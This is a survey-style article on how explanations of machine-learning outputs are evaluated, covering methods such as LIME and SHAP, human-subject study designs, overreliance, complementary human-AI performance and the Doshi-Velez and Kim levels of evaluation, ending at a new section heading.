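# From proxy tasks to decision outcomes in evaluating AI explanations

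## What a study of AI explanations can measure

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops ways to make a machine-learning model's output understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from past examples how to turn an input, such as a patient's record, into an output, such as a diagnosis. Many accurate models combine their inputs through so many steps that even specialists cannot follow the calculation. Researchers in the field use "explanation" to mean anything a system presents to a person to make a model's output understandable.

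In much of the experimental work, a model produces an output for a case, and a person sees that output with an explanation before deciding the case. A fraud analyst, for example, might see a risk score for a purchase and the reasons for it, then approve or block the purchase. Organisations keep a person in charge of such decisions where errors have serious consequences or where the law requires it. The explanation is meant to help that person tell a sound output from a faulty one. Studies of whether it does have reached different results, partly because they measure different things and partly because they compare the person who has an explanation with different alternatives.

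### Kinds of explanation

The most studied kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it pushed the model's output up or down. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a widely used method called LIME. It makes many altered copies of a single case, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of a handful of features to the outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as pushing towards flu and the absence of fatigue as pushing away from it. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any model, but the weighted sum approximates the model only for cases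 close to the one being explained.

One of the paper's examples shows why such lists are appealing. A program that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of test posts. LIME showed that the program's outputs depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

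In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations that consist of a starting number plus one contribution for each feature. Their method, SHAP, starts from the model's average output and divides the difference between that average and the output for a given case among the features. Because a feature's contribution depends on which features were added before it, SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, and averages each contribution over every order in which the features could be added.

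Suppose a model's estimates of default risk average 20% across borrowers, and its estimate for one applicant is 50%. If income comes first, it raises the estimate from 20% to 30%, and a missed payment then raises it to 50%. If the missed payment comes first, it raises the estimate from 20% to 45%, and income adds the last 5 points. Averaged over the two orders, income contributes 7.5 points and the missed payment 22.5, for a total of 30. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of contributions of this form has three properties: the contributions add up to the model's output, a missing feature contributes nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. Exact values take a lot of computation, so in practice programs approximate them. The proof does not show whether people who see the contributions make better decisions.

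The remaining kinds are simpler to describe, and the survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) gives examples of each:

- Heat maps colour the regions of an image that counted most. Some methods find those regions by calculating how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part of the input. For text, the equivalent is to highlight words.
- Similar examples are past cases that resemble the present one, with their known outcomes. A system that estimates the price of a house might show comparable houses and what they sold for.
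- Rules take an if-then form. Some are the path a case took through a decision tree. Others state conditions that guarantee the output whatever the remaining features are. A close relative, the counterfactual explanation, names a change that would have altered the output: the applicant would have got the loan with an income $10,000 higher.
- Generated text gives reasons in ordinary sentences.

In many experiments, researchers write the model's outputs and the explanations by hand. This gives them full control over what participants see, but the results apply to an explanation format and may not hold for the explanations an actual method would produce.

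### Four kinds of measurement

Researchers can evaluate an explanation method without participants by measuring a property of the explanation itself. The usual property is faithfulness, meaning how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computed. For LIME, they can check how closely the simple weighted sum matches the model's outputs on the altered copies of the input.

A study can also measure whether people learn to predict the model. In this task, which researchers call forward prediction or forward simulation, a participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct.

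A third option is to ask people whether they trust the system, find the explanation helpful, or feel they understand it. A fourth is to give participants the real choice, let them use or ignore the AI, and score their choices by accuracy, time taken or money lost. These four options differ from the better-known three levels of evaluation proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sort studies by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

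Studies often measure users' opinions because they are easy to collect. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) cites 29 studies under trust, which its definition links to a user's perceived confidence in the system. It cites 23 under task performance and two under reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record. The two can differ, since a person may distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust one highly without ever checking its advice.

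The choice of measure probably explains some of the disagreement in the field. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an earlier survey which found that user studies often gave inconsistent results on trust, usability, understanding and performance. That survey attributed the inconsistency mainly to the variety of evaluation methods.

### What the explanation is compared with

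Even a study that measures decisions needs something to compare them with. Four conditions matter:

1. The person decides alone.
2. The AI decides alone. This takes no participants, since researchers only have to score the model on the same cases.
3. The person decides after seeing the AI's output.
4. The person decides after seeing the output and an explanation of it.

Only comparing the last two conditions isolates the incremental effect, which is the change the explanation causes when the person already has the output. The first and fourth conditions differ in both the output and the explanation, so any gain between them could come entirely from the output. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) points to this flaw in an influential study in which anaesthetists tried to anticipate low blood oxygen during surgery. The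 study compared doctors who had a model with explanations against doctors who had neither. The doctors did better with the system, but the design gives no evidence about whether the explanations helped.

A study also needs to define "the output" carefully. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the third condition showed the model's recommendation and its confidence, an estimate of how likely the recommendation is to be right. Most models can supply this estimate, so an explanation is worth having only if it helps beyond what the estimate already does. A study that omits confidence from its baseline could credit the explanation with information that the estimate alone would have conveyed.

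A gap between the third and fourth conditions may not come from the explanation's content, because any extra text could make people slow down and think. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore added two conditions with placebo explanations to their study of fraud analysts. One showed randomly chosen features, and the other showed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a transaction's timestamp or the last two digits of an internet address. If a real explanation does no better than the placebos, its content did not cause the improvement.

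### An invented example

The following figures are invented. People judge whether each of 100 insurance claims is genuine or fraudulent, and the AI's answer is right for 80 of them. The table gives the number of correct decisions in each condition, split by whether the AI was right.

| Condition | Correct where the AI is right (80 claims) | Correct where the AI is wrong (20 claims) | Correct in total (100 claims) |
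|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Person with the AI's output | 70 | 7 | 77 |
| Person with output and explanation | 74 | 4 | 78 |

An author could truthfully report that people who had the AI's output and explanations got 8 more claims right than people working alone, that adding the explanations to the output raised the total by 1, from 77 to 78, or that the team did worse than the AI alone, which got 80 right.

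Each comparison suits a different choice. For an insurer that must by law have a person decide every claim, the 8 points are relevant when it considers buying the whole system. If it already has the model and is deciding whether to pay for an explanation feature, the relevant figure is 1 point. If it is free to automate, the relevant figure is the 2 points it loses by keeping the person.

The incremental effect is also the hardest to establish because it is so small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% significance level, assuming independent decisions, a study needs roughly 470 decisions per condition if the rise is from 70% to 78%, and about 27,000 if it is from 77% to 78%. An experiment with a few hundred decisions per condition can therefore be large enough to show that people with explanations do better than people alone, but far too small to detect the incremental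 effect.

Now suppose the same participants take a forward-prediction test and, when shown the explanation, correctly predict the AI's output for 95 of 100 claims. This result is consistent with everything in the table. The test compares each guess with the AI's output, not with the truth about the claim, so a participant earns a point for predicting that the AI will pass a fraudulent claim. To decide that claim correctly, the participant would also have to realise that the AI's output is wrong. A participant who predicted every output perfectly and copied it would decide 80 claims correctly.

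### Overreliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines overreliance as how often people agree with an incorrect AI, and calls the opposite error, rejecting a correct output, underreliance. In the invented example, people who see only the output accept 13 of the AI's 20 errors, a rate of 65%. With the explanation they accept 16, or 80%. They also reject fewer correct outputs, 6 instead of 10, which more than offsets the 3 extra errors and raises accuracy by one point. The explanation made people more accepting of the AI in general, and accuracy rose because the AI is usually right.

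People who saw the explanation could also have reached 78 by getting 68 right where the AI was right and 10 where it was wrong. Overreliance would then have fallen to 50%, and the explanation would have worked roughly as its designers hoped. A study that reports only accuracy cannot distinguish these cases. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes work that does not measure overreliance and checks only whether the person and the AI together do better than the person alone.

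The rate of agreement with a wrong AI also counts mistakes that people would have made without help. In the example, people working alone misjudge 8 of the 20 claims that the AI gets wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, they would have "agreed" with the AI on those 8 without seeing its output. To address this, people in many experiments answer first, then see the AI's advice and can change their answer. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this sequence and four showed the advice from the start (some did both). The sequence reveals who changed from a right answer to a wrong one, but having to commit to an answer first may change how people treat the advice.

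*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, uses "overreliance" more broadly, to include delegating decisions that a person should not have delegated. Counting how often people accept the AI's errors does not measure this kind of overreliance.

### Complementary performance

Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In the example, a team would need at least 81 correct decisions, and neither team reaches that. A team could reach 92 if the person accepted all 80 correct outputs and kept their own judgement on the 12 claims where they are right and the AI is wrong. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property, so teams with 81 and 92 correct decisions would both qualify, and studies need to report the size of the gain separately.

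Real experiments have often had results like those of the invented one. Bansal and colleagues collected earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and compared the teams' results with those of the AI alone. In one study, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In another, people estimating house prices alone were off by $331,000 on average, the team by $232,000 and the AI by $200,000. The original claims of improvement were accurate, but the teams did worse than the AI alone in every study where the comparison was possible.

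The same split appears when researchers pool many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI, with and without explanations. It used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two groups as a multiple of the typical spread within the groups. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers generative AI and a nearly entirely new set of studies. It found the same pattern, with g = 0.53 against people alone and −0.35 against the better of the two. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had also scored the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the update, and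 people checked only small samples by hand.

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between systems with and without explanations. In 2026, they found larger gains over people alone where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But the 2026 result compares different experiments with one another, and those that include explanations may also differ in their tasks, participants and models. They call this part of their analysis exploratory and say that it cannot establish causes. It also uses people alone as its baseline, so it does not measure the incremental effect of adding an explanation to the AI's output. Measuring that effect takes an experiment that randomly assigns people or cases to AI output with or without an explanation.

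## The 2017 taxonomy of evaluation levels and the practice it answered

For a long time, researchers could call a model interpretable without running that kind of experiment. Doshi-Velez and Kim reviewed the field in 2017 and found that such claims typically rested on one of two arguments. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application, or in a simplified version of one, and inferred that people must have been able to interpret it. Others declared a class of models interpretable and wrote an algorithm to find the best model in that class. Popular classes included rule lists and sparse linear models, which are weighted sums of a few inputs.

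Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, reproduce a 2015 rule list that an algorithm learned from the records of 12,586 patients. It estimates the risk of a stroke in the year after a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. A doctor reads down its seven lines and stops at the first that fits the patient. The first line gives a risk of 58.9% for patients over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body, and the second gives 47.8% for any remaining patient with a cerebrovascular disorder. Murdoch and colleagues call the list easy for even non-technical practitioners to understand quickly. That is plausible, but they cite no experiment testing it with practitioners.

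Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such judgements were a reasonable first check, since the people making them are human readers too, but objected that the judgements leave most comparisons open. Such judgements cannot settle whether all rule lists are equally interpretable, or whether a model with few features is easier to understand than one that compares each case with a few typical examples. Nor can they settle whether a doctor at a bedside and a scientist with a week to spare need the same kind of interpretability.

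Researchers who explained an existing complex model, instead of building a simple one, often relied on pictures. Murdoch and colleagues describe papers that show a few "cherry-picked" explanations that look sensible, and they object that readers cannot falsify these examples or generalize from them to the rest of the data. Four years after the taxonomy, *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations with people, reported that papers still often argued for a method with a handful of examples.

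### Word intrusion, 2009

Researchers working on topic models had the same habit, which prompted an early test with people. A topic model finds themes in a large collection of documents without anyone labelling them. It represents each topic as a set of probabilities for the words in the vocabulary, and each document as a mixture of topics. A topic whose most probable words are "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting" looks like a theme about art. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) observed that most papers on these models either displayed some topics or simply asserted that they were meaningful. To compare models numerically, researchers used held-out likelihood, which is how probable a model trained on most of the documents makes the words in the rest. This score doesn't measure whether the topics make sense to people.

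Chang and colleagues measured that with two tasks. In word intrusion, a participant sees six words in random order and picks the one that does not belong. Five are the most probable words of one topic, and the sixth, the intruder, has a low probability in that topic and a high probability in another. If the topic is coherent, the intruder is easy to find. For example, most people pick "apple" out of dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. In topic intrusion, the participant sees a document's title and opening sentences with four topics. The model assigned three of these topics to the document, and the participant picks the one that does not belong.

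*Reading Tea Leaves* fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics each, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, did each task, for 7 to 15 cents per set of ten. The main measure was the share of workers who found the word planted among a topic's own words. In one topic of mostly political words, such as "committee" and "legislation", seven of the eight workers missed the planted word and chose "taxis", which the model had put in the topic.

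The correlated topic model generally had the best computed scores but did worst in tests with people. Within each kind of model, people tended to find fewer intruders when held-out likelihood was higher. Chang and colleagues advised developers to rely on evaluations tied to real-world tasks rather than on likelihood.

The experiment is good evidence that held-out likelihood does not measure coherence, but weaker evidence that coherence falls as likelihood rises. Each trend line runs through only three points, one for each number of topics. The correlated topic model had the highest likelihood in three of the six comparisons, although it came first in five of six on a second computed score, the average rank it gave to words that appeared in the unseen documents. Its largest lead in likelihood over the best-known rival, latent Dirichlet allocation, works out to about 4% more probability per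 word. Chang and colleagues also suggest that the test itself may have penalised this model. It learns which topics tend to occur together, so an intruder from a closely related topic would be hard to spot even if both topics were coherent. On topic intrusion, only the correlated topic model got worse as likelihood rose, while the other two models barely changed.

### The LIME experiments, 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME, their feature-attribution method, with computed scores, with simulated users and finally with people. For the computed score, they trained classifiers simple enough that they knew which features, ten at most, each output depended on. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those features. The simulated users were programs that marked an output as untrustworthy if discounting the untrustworthy features in its explanation changed it. These programs use every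 number in an explanation, so the test measures how much information the explanation contains, but a real reader may take in less.

The first experiment with people used the newsgroup program that relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". Its accuracy fell from 94.0% on newsgroup posts to 57.3% on new web pages about Christianity and atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second version after deleting many of the misleading words, and it scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone who chose by the usual test accuracy would therefore have picked the worse program. Mechanical Turk workers saw explanations from both programs side by side for six documents, with at most six words in each explanation, and said which program would do better in the real world.

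Two groups of 100 workers saw LIME explanations, and two more groups of 100 saw explanations from a simpler method, which removes the most influential words one at a time until the output changes. Within each pair, one group saw randomly chosen documents and the other saw documents an algorithm had picked to cover the important words without repetition. Most workers in every group chose correctly, but they did so more often with LIME than with the simpler method, and more often with the algorithm's documents than with random ones.

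No group made the choice using only the documents and the programs' outputs, so the experiment compares explanations with one another but cannot show how much any explanation adds. The comparison with test accuracy does not show this either, because it compares people who saw explanations with a rule for choosing models, not with people who saw none.

In the second experiment, workers tried to repair the worse program. Ten workers each looked at explanations for ten documents and marked words that the program should ignore. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the program on each worker's choices and showed each of the ten new versions to five more workers. After a third round they had 250 versions. Accuracy on the web pages, which no worker ever saw, rose over the rounds, and each final version took under 11 minutes of people's work. Workers also largely agreed on which words to remove, with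 at least half of them choosing 174 of the about 200 words removed along an average path.

This experiment comes closest in the paper to measuring a decision outcome, because the researchers could score the consequence of every deletion. But it had no comparison group that deleted words from a plain list of the program's vocabulary. Many people would delete "Posting" from such a list without knowing how much weight the program gave it.

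The third experiment is the best known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the program learned to detect snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and said whether they trusted the program and how they thought it worked. They answered again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs. Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the program and 12 mentioned snow or the background. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

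The change is large for such a small sample, but the explanations may not account for all of it. The same students answered the same questions twice about the same photographs, and there was no control group that looked again without explanations. The program was also deliberately bad, so distrust was the only right answer. An explanation that made students suspicious of every model, good or bad, would have produced the same fall from 10 to 3.

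In all three experiments, people judged or repaired a faulty model as a whole. None of them had to accept or reject an output to decide a case, which is what a fraud analyst does with a risk score.

### The three levels

Doshi-Velez and Kim define a system as interpretable if it allows an explanation that a person can understand. They argue that the need for explanation comes from incompleteness, meaning that nobody can write down everything the system should achieve. For example, a bank may want a loan model to be fair but be unable to list in advance every form of discrimination. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty, which can be calculated, as when an engineer works out how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is. A system needs no explanation if its errors matter little or long use has shown that it works, as with a machine that sorts letters by postal code.

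On this view, explanations are a way to check for faults that no available score captures. The natural test of an explanation is whether people who have it find more errors, learn new facts or discriminate less. That test is expensive, and the taxonomy orders the alternatives by how far they depart from it.

| Level | Who takes part, and in what | Cost | When Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it appropriate |
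|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts in the field do the real task, or a shorter or partial version of it | Highest: experts' time and a demanding design | The researcher has a concrete application in mind, such as diagnosing a particular disease |
| Human-grounded | People, who may be laypeople, do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one | Lower: more people available, and no experts to pay | The question is general, such as which explanations people grasp under severe time pressure |
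| Functionally grounded | Nobody: the researcher computes a score from a formal definition of interpretability | Lowest: no participants and no ethics approval | People have already validated the model class or the scored property; possibly also when a method is immature or a human experiment would be unethical |

For the first level, Doshi-Velez and Kim borrow a standard from research on human-computer interaction, where researchers judge a homework-hint system by whether students do better on a later test. They call one baseline important, how well explanations written by people help other people do the task, but do not mention a baseline in which experts see the model's output without an explanation. A study can therefore belong to the most realistic level and still not measure the effect of adding the explanation, as was the case with the study of anaesthetists and low blood oxygen.

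They suggest three experiments for the second level:

- In binary forced choice, a participant sees two explanations and picks the better one. This turns the old "looks sensible" judgement into a count.
- Forward simulation is the task of predicting the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim treat word intrusion as a form of it, because the worker has to tell what the model really produced from a corrupted version.
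- In counterfactual simulation, a participant sees an input, an explanation and the output, and says what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

The three tasks differ in how demanding they are. Someone can prefer an explanation that misdescribes the model, and a forced choice will not expose the mistake. In forward simulation, a misleading explanation should lead to wrong predictions of the model's output.

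According to "Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning", a human-grounded test should ideally depend only on the quality of the explanation, whether or not the model's output is correct. Researchers can therefore compare explanations of a good model with explanations of a poor one, but the test does not address whether to believe the output.

### When a computed score is enough

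Researchers have repeated the names of the three levels more faithfully than the conditions attached to the third, functionally grounded evaluation, which uses computed scores. Doshi-Velez and Kim call it most appropriate once people have already validated a class of models or a regularizer, for example in a human-grounded experiment. A regularizer is a penalty that pushes a learning algorithm towards models with some property, such as using few features. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that computed scores may also suit methods that are not yet mature and cases where human experiments would be unethical.

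Both of their example experiments come with a note in brackets that someone must first have run experiments with people. In one, a researcher raises the accuracy of a kind of model already proven to be interpretable. In the other, a researcher shows that a method produces sparser models than its rivals. Suppose experiments have shown that people predict a linear model's output better when it has fewer features. If a new algorithm's models use 5 features where a rival's use 12, those experiments justify treating the difference as a gain for people. Without them, the comparison would show only that the new models are smaller.

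Even when earlier experiments have validated a proxy, they support only claims about what they tested. If participants in those experiments predicted outputs, then there is evidence that sparsity makes outputs easier to predict, but its effect on decisions remains open. Doshi-Velez and Kim's own example of a usable proxy is also weaker than their rule requires, because it relies on the reputation of decision trees, which have been "considered interpretable in many situations".

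Some later summaries keep the condition of prior validation. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) states that this kind of evaluation works best when someone has validated the model class in at least a human-grounded setting. Others present the third level mainly as the convenient one. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) calls it arguably most appropriate for early feasibility studies and the simplest to carry out. *Explain To Decide* (2023) lists three circumstances in which it is most beneficial: researchers cannot get ethics approval, the method is still in development, or an experiment on people raises ethical concerns. This list omits prior validation but includes the burden of getting approval, which the 2017 paper gives only as a reason computed scores are appealing.

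The meaning of "functionally-grounded" has also changed. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language-processing models, uses the term for faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind scores for properties such as sparsity that are supposed to make a model understandable. The two can conflict, since a decision tree 40 levels deep might copy a complex model almost perfectly but be unreadable, while a three-level tree is readable but may be wrong about the model.

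A faithfulness score can support the claim that an explanation is accurate without any earlier human experiment, but the claim that the explanation helps people needs one.

### A matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted evidence from each level to inform the others. They listed the open questions: which computed scores suit which real applications, which simplified tasks keep the essence of a real one, and what a good score should capture.

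To find out, they proposed building a large table. Each row is a real task, each column is a method, and each cell records how well people did on that task with that method. One cell might hold the result for doctors who use a decision tree less than four levels deep to identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States. With enough cells filled, a researcher could apply matrix factorisation, a technique that online shops use to predict which products a customer will like. It assigns a few numbers to each row and each column, chosen so that multiplying a row's numbers by the matching numbers for a column and adding the products approximately reproduces the known cells. The same numbers then predict the empty ones.

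Suppose, as an invented example, that a rule list adds 6 percentage points to accuracy in bedside diagnosis and 3 points in loan audits, and that showing similar past cases adds 2 points in bedside diagnosis. If each gain is the task's value multiplied by the method's value, all three results fit when diagnosis is 2, loan audits are 1, rule lists are 3 and similar cases are 1. The predicted gain from showing similar cases in loan audits, which nobody has tested, is then 1 × 1, or 1 point. The researcher would still have to work out what the values stand for. Perhaps bedside diagnosis scores 2 because doctors have little time, which further experiments could check.

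Doshi-Velez and Kim listed factors that they expected to find. For tasks, they proposed:

- whether the person needs to understand the model in general or one output, as with the overall drivers of galaxy formation and the reasons for one loan refusal;
- which part of the problem is incomplete, and how badly;
- how much time the person has;
- what the person already knows, since experts may prefer a larger model that confirms familiar facts.

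For methods, the factors describe the units of an explanation, called cognitive chunks. A chunk might be a raw measurement, a meaningful group such as "neurological disorder", or a typical example. The proposed factors are the form of the chunks, their number, whether they build on one another in a hierarchy, how they combine (for instance, whether increasing one always moves the output in the same direction), and how the explanation presents uncertainty. Researchers could vary each factor in cheap, simplified tasks to see which methods work best.

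Filling a table of ten tasks by ten methods would take 110 experimental conditions if each task also had one condition without explanations. At the sample sizes worked out earlier for the invented insurance claims, detecting effects as large as 8 points would take roughly 52,000 decisions in all, and detecting effects of 1 point would take about 3 million. People qualified for each task would have to make these decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged the expense and proposed spreading it through shared collections of problems, such as clinical cases in which the clinician knows something the model does not, along with experts who had agreed to do paid evaluation work.

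Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, supported the analysis but warned that its factors would be biased unless the table covered methods, fields and performance measures evenly. For example, if most of the rule lists came from experiments with doctors and most of the heat maps from experiments with online workers, a factor that separated rule lists from heat maps could reflect either the format or the audience.

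*Explanation from Specification* (2020) takes up the 2017 proposal but makes finding the factors a separate task, which then guides the design of the algorithm. That proposal was to derive the factors from measured performance, so factors found another way would still need to be tested against what people achieve.

### Matching the evaluation to the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim concluded from the taxonomy that a study's type of evaluation should match its claim. They wanted readers to be as sceptical of a mismatch as of a paper about reliability that reported only accuracy. Researchers who claim to help with a particular application should test in that application or run a human experiment on a closely related task. If they claim to have found a better way of optimising a class of models under some definition of interpretability, a computed score is the right evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim also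 asked researchers to report which part of the problem is incomplete, the level of their evaluation, and the task and method factors involved.

Under this rule, a study with no participants can be sound. The error is to draw a conclusion at one level from evidence at another, as when a researcher computes a sparsity score and concludes that doctors will make better diagnoses. The LIME paper only partly follows the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues claimed that non-experts could choose between classifiers and improve them, and they tested non-experts on those tasks. But they also wrote that a doctor is much better placed to decide with the help of a model if it provides intelligible explanations, and they ran no experiment with doctors.

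The rule does not define what counts as a closely related task, which Doshi-Velez and Kim list as an open question. The levels alone are not enough to answer it, because a task can resemble the real one in subject matter but require a different kind of judgement.

### Faithful and persuasive explanations

Other frameworks from the same years differed most on what kind of explanation might do well in an experiment with people. Herman's paper, which reports no experiment, distinguishes descriptive from persuasive explanations. A descriptive explanation is as faithful to the model as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some faithfulness to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or limits. Shortening a decision tree so that a person can understand it is persuasive in this sense, so the word does not imply bad intent.

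Herman worries that the field will drift towards explanations that please people, even if nobody intends it. People understand and trust a model more readily when it matches what they already believe. If those beliefs are wrong, a test based on trust or understanding can give a higher score to an explanation that agrees with them than to one that reports what the model does. Researchers then publish the highest-scoring methods, and others imitate them.

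A faithful heat map for the wolf classifier highlights the snow, but one that highlights the animal's face looks more sensible. Graduate students who know about misleading correlations may learn more from the first, while a participant who picks the better-looking explanation would probably choose the second. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) describes a widely used measure with this weakness. People mark the parts of an image or text that they consider important, and the researcher checks how well the explanation agrees. This measure would score the heat map of the face higher. The paper calls such agreement "persuasibility" and counts it in an explanation's favour.

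Later evidence fits part of Herman's concern. Participants in *HIVE* found 60% of the explanations for incorrect outputs convincing, and they preferred a model with explanations to one without. This shows that explanations can make errors look reasonable, but not that a whole field comes to select methods because they agree with users, which is the slower effect Herman predicted.

Herman proposed two remedies. Researchers could first build the most faithful explanation possible in a given format, judge it by computed scores, and only then simplify it for people, so that the loss of faithfulness stays visible. Or they could write the pull of the user's beliefs into the formula that the explanation method minimises, as the term

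C × Σ (what the user expects − what the explanation predicts)²

where the sum runs over cases and C, between 0 and 1, expresses how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation's. A larger C bends the explanation further towards what users expect. The advantage is that someone has to choose or measure C, whereas in an ordinary user test the same pull operates unseen. Herman admits the cost, since it requires knowing what users expect across many cases.

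Murdoch and colleagues list faithfulness as one of three requirements. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the data, descriptive accuracy is how well the explanation captures the model, and relevancy is whether the explanation gives a particular audience insight into its problem. A new method has to improve at least one without unduly harming the others. They also suggest a way to measure descriptive accuracy when nobody knows what a complex model has learned. A researcher invents a simple process, generates a large dataset from it, and trains a model until its predictions are nearly perfect. The model has then probably learned something close to the invented process, though a model can sometimes reach the right predictions by another route. The researcher can then check whether the explanation recovers the invented process.

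### Satisfaction, understanding and performance

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, ran a programme on explainable AI that included task performance among its measures. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues made recommendations to that programme and set out the broadest list of measures in this group. They start from the premise that good explanations satisfy users, satisfied users form a better mental model of the AI (an understanding of how it works and where it fails), and a better mental model leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They propose separate measures for these steps and add curiosity, because a person who feels no gap in their knowledge will not look for an explanation.

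Hoffman and colleagues' work on satisfaction shows that a questionnaire takes a lot of effort to develop and can establish little alone. At a DARPA-sponsored meeting, 35 people rated whether each proposed item belonged in a scale of satisfaction with explanations. The index of agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across groups, against a recommended minimum of 0.50, and Hoffman and colleagues counted items rated "useful but not essential" as agreement. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good explanations and deliberately bad ones, which contained irrelevant details and false statements. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. Hoffman and colleagues report p < .08 and conclude that the scale is valid. The F statistic they print, .455, does not match that p-value, though 4.55 would. At best, the scale separates good explanations from plainly defective ones, which leaves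 open whether people who score higher on it perform better.

They hypothesize that performance should improve when users receive satisfying explanations and should depend on how good their mental models are. But they warn readers not to take the link for granted, because in one earlier study, people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour better. In another, people ran a simulated industrial process well while understanding it poorly or wrongly. They therefore recommend using more than one method to find out what users understand. They accept the prediction task as a quick method if participants also rate their confidence and explain their predictions.

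Hoffman and colleagues come closer than Doshi-Velez and Kim to isolating an explanation's effect on performance. They suggest comparing people who use the full system with people who use it with the explanation feature disabled in some way. But they also call ease of adoption perhaps the most powerful and direct test of a system, and add that many users may adopt one because of shallow explanations. By Herman's argument, that test would favour explanations users like, even if they are less informative.

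Murdoch and colleagues consider the strongest evidence of a method's relevancy to be its use in solving a real problem. One of their examples is a model trained on 14,199 pneumonia patients, which associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Asthmatic patients had survived more often because hospitals treated them aggressively, and researchers found the mistake by reading the model's curves. Without that check, using the model would have given asthmatic patients lower priority for hospital care. Murdoch and colleagues rank experiments with crowdworkers below such cases because the participants are not the intended audience.

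A solved problem shows that an explanation can help, but not how often explanations do, because nobody counts the times researchers read similar curves and missed a fault or saw one that was not there. Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded experiments would measure that rate, but they require experts' time.

| Framework | Faithfulness to the model | What people understand | What people feel or prefer | What people achieve |
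|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | No separate measure | Forward and counterfactual simulation | Forced choice between explanations | Experts' results on the real task |
| Herman | The first aim, which computed scores can check | A goal that can conflict with faithfulness | A source of bias | No measure proposed |
| Hoffman and colleagues | No separate measure | Mental models, by several methods | Satisfaction, trust, curiosity | Results of the person and AI together |
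| Murdoch and colleagues | Descriptive accuracy | Part of relevancy | Trust ratings in crowdworker studies | Solving a problem in the field |

All four want more than a sensible-looking example and accept that the right explanation depends on who will use it. They differ over which kinds of evidence can replace others. Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that less demanding tests, once validated, could replace more demanding tests of performance. Hoffman and colleagues suggest the reverse. They would study the mental models of 10 to 12 people in depth and, if the quality of those models tracks performance, use performance in place of the slower analysis of understanding. Either substitution requires a study showing that understanding and performance rise and fall together on the same system.

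## Scores computed without people, and how they compare with human results

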